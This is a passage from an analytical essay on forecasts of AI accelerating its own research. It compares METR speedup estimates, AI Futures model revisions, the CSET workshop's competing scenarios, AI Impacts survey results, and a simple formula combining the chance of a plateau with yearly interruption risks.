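One of their methods is to rerun the simulations and keep only those in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2x in May makes the date later, because it implies slower growth up to November. Simpler extrapolations, such as extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

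The filtered result deserves less weight than the others. If fewer than one in 25 simulations match what happened, the model may be missing something important, and selecting the few that match doesn't fix that. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

The forecasters have also changed direction more than once. The December model moved Lifland's forecast for automated coding about five years later than in AI 2027. About two of those years came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. At one point the group judged that the gain from AI was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted for that date. In November they judged that the gain was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, part of the December correction was a mistake.

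Other forecasters had also expected less. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. That forecast could still be right. If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the bottom of METR's range, and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be about 1.2x.

People reacting to the November forecasts disagree mostly about how much to trust a few months of data from one company. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and has called for a pause. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that forecasters rely too much on tests with clear right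 answers. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the length of task that its models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures, while the November forecasts depend heavily on Anthropic. The two companies may really differ. Naam's data are also more relevant to when AI will work without people than to how fast people can work with its help.

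### Why the evidence may not settle it

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss automated AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe a split between participants who expected rapid progress to very advanced AI and others who expected slower progress and an early plateau. People often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works:

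- In an explosion, AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement helps it overcome the next bottleneck. Its contribution grows from perhaps 20% to 10x, 100x and 1,000x.
- In a fizzle, AI also takes over the research, but the results are too small to keep improving its abilities, which level off.
- In the Amdahl's law picture, AI never learns to do some of the work, such as devising new research programmes, so people set the pace. The arithmetic is the same as for a laboratory waiting for mice to age.
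- In the expanding-pie picture, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may go very fast, but it continues to need them.

Each side can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. When the workshop took place, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected a plateau could see this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while someone who expected an explosion could blame the software around the model and predict a burst of progress once it was fixed. Rapid automation can also be read in two ways. It may be speeding up the automation of everything else, or AI may be finishing the tasks that are easy to describe and check before it reaches the harder ones.

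METR's twofold speedup is compatible with all four pictures. Under Amdahl's law, for example, AI would only need to have greatly sped up a little over half of the work.

Toner and colleagues list indicators that companies could collect, but warn that these may not resolve the disagreement in advance. The table shows some of these indicators and the results that would favour each side.

| Indicator | Favours further acceleration | Favours a plateau or a lasting human role |
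|---|---|---|
| Messy tasks, with vague goals and results that are hard to measure | AI improves on them as quickly as on tidy tasks | AI falls further behind on them |
| Progress from engineering to experiments, then ideas, then strategy | Each step takes less time than the last | AI stalls before ideas or strategy |
| What human researchers do all day | They run out of work that AI can't do | They keep finding new work that AI can't do |
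| Compute for experiments that AI designs | Its share grows quickly | People continue to design most experiments |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | It falls faster and faster | It falls more slowly despite more automation |

The third row is the best way to tell an explosion from an expanding pie, because research could speed up equally in both for a while. The last row comes closest to measuring software progress directly, but it can't separate the effect of better AI researchers from that of larger budgets unless the company also publishes how many people and chips it used.

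Tests exist for coding and for running experiments, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for coming up with ideas or setting strategy. Those abilities matter most for full automation, so clear evidence that it is approaching might appear only shortly before it arrives. The workshop's participants agreed that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed about how likely it was.

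### What larger surveys have asked

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. One question presented an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. More than half of the respondents thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. The proportion was 54% in the 2022 survey and 51% in the 2016 survey.

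Asked about a much longer period, the median respondent in 2022 gave an 80% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within thirty years of human-level machine intelligence. Together, the answers suggest that most of these researchers expect a tenfold speedup eventually but are evenly divided on whether it would come quickly.

Both questions concern technology as a whole, so they set a higher bar than a 10x speedup in AI research alone. They cover how fast progress would become but not how long that pace would last, so someone could answer yes while expecting only a few months of it. The answers also depend on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date for AI that outperforms people was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation. Because these framing effects are so large, the survey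 is better evidence that researchers take a tenfold speedup seriously than of how likely one is.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI research more directly in a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people who have predicted well in the past. Participants estimated how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027. This wording separates disagreement about when AI will be good enough from disagreement about how much difference it will then make, whereas a date for human-level AI combines them.

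Eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion, and the outcome isn't known yet. METR's estimate for Anthropic reaches 3x only at the top of its range. The institute has a longer record of forecasting what AI can do, and its forecasters have been too cautious about that. In its 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 2035. AI reached it in 2025. That is a reason to doubt low forecasts of AI's abilities, but a group could underestimate those abilities and still be right that experiments will slow research down.

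### Combining a plateau with an interruption

Most of these forecasts leave out part of the risk. The AI Futures forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, and AI Impacts asked what would happen once human-level AI existed. A forecast that research will actually reach 10x has to include the chance that something stops it first:

chance of reaching 10x = chance if nothing interrupts × (1 − yearly risk of interruption)^years

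Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there is a 20% chance that research would reach 10x if nothing interrupted it, and that it would take four years to complete a first year at that pace. The other 80% covers every way in which research could plateau too early. If the risk of an interruption is 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for four years is 0.95^4, or 81%, and the chance of reaching 10x is about 16%. At 20% a year, the chance of avoiding an interruption is 41%, and the chance of reaching 10x is about 8%. (The exponential formula used earlier for disasters gives 9% in the second case, because it treats the risk as continuous.)

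| Yearly risk of interruption | One-year wait | Four-year wait | Ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| 5% | 19% | 16% | 12% |
| 20% | 16% | 8% | 2% |

The chance of reaching very large speedups if nothing interrupts the research matters most, because the overall chance is proportional to it and people disagree about it widely. With a four-year wait and a 5% yearly risk of interruption, raising it from 5% to 60% raises the overall chance from 4% to 49%. Tadepalli's simulations, which exploded 49% of the time, and the AI Futures Model's cap of 2x to 201x suggest that a range this wide is not unreasonable. Cutting the yearly risk from 5% to 1% adds only three percentage points to the original overall chance of 16%.

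The risk of interruption becomes as important only when it is high and the wait is long. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for war, pandemics and depressions total about 2.6% a year, which would reduce the 20% to 18% over four years. Someone would have to expect a deliberate halt or a disaster caused by AI itself to put the yearly risk at 20%. If the November forecasts are right and the wait is closer to one year, outside disasters hardly affect the result.

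### Why the risks are not independent

The formula uses the same yearly risk whether or not research is heading for 10x. But a government is more likely to stop AI research, or attack a rival's data centres, if the research is going very fast. Suppose the yearly risk is 20% in the one case in five where research could reach 10x, and 1.25% in the other four. The average is still 5%, but the chance of reaching 10x is 8% instead of 16%, because it depends only on the risk in the cases where research could get that far.

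Faster progress also leaves less time for a catastrophe, which works in the opposite direction. If research that could reach 10x took two years to get there instead of four, a 5% yearly risk would reduce the 20% only to 18%. In the AI Futures Model, faster accelerations tend to start earlier. A feedback loop at least as strong as AI 2027's occurred in 17% of all its simulations, but in 35% of those that automated coding in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this is realistic. He thought a later start could lead to a faster acceleration, because companies would have far more computing power by then.

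Some events, such as an invasion of Taiwan or a loss of investor confidence, could both interrupt research and make a plateau more likely by leaving researchers short of chips. Multiplying separate probabilities for an interruption and a plateau would miss this connection.

The formula also treats every interruption as permanent. If research stopped for two years and then resumed where it left off, reaching 10x would take six years instead of four. With a 5% yearly risk of a permanent stop, that delay would lower the chance of reaching 10x only from 16% to 15%. The three pauses of 2026 were far too short to make a noticeable difference. People often allow for wars and halts when they give an overall probability. If the 20% already includes those risks, multiplying it by the chance of avoiding them counts them twice.
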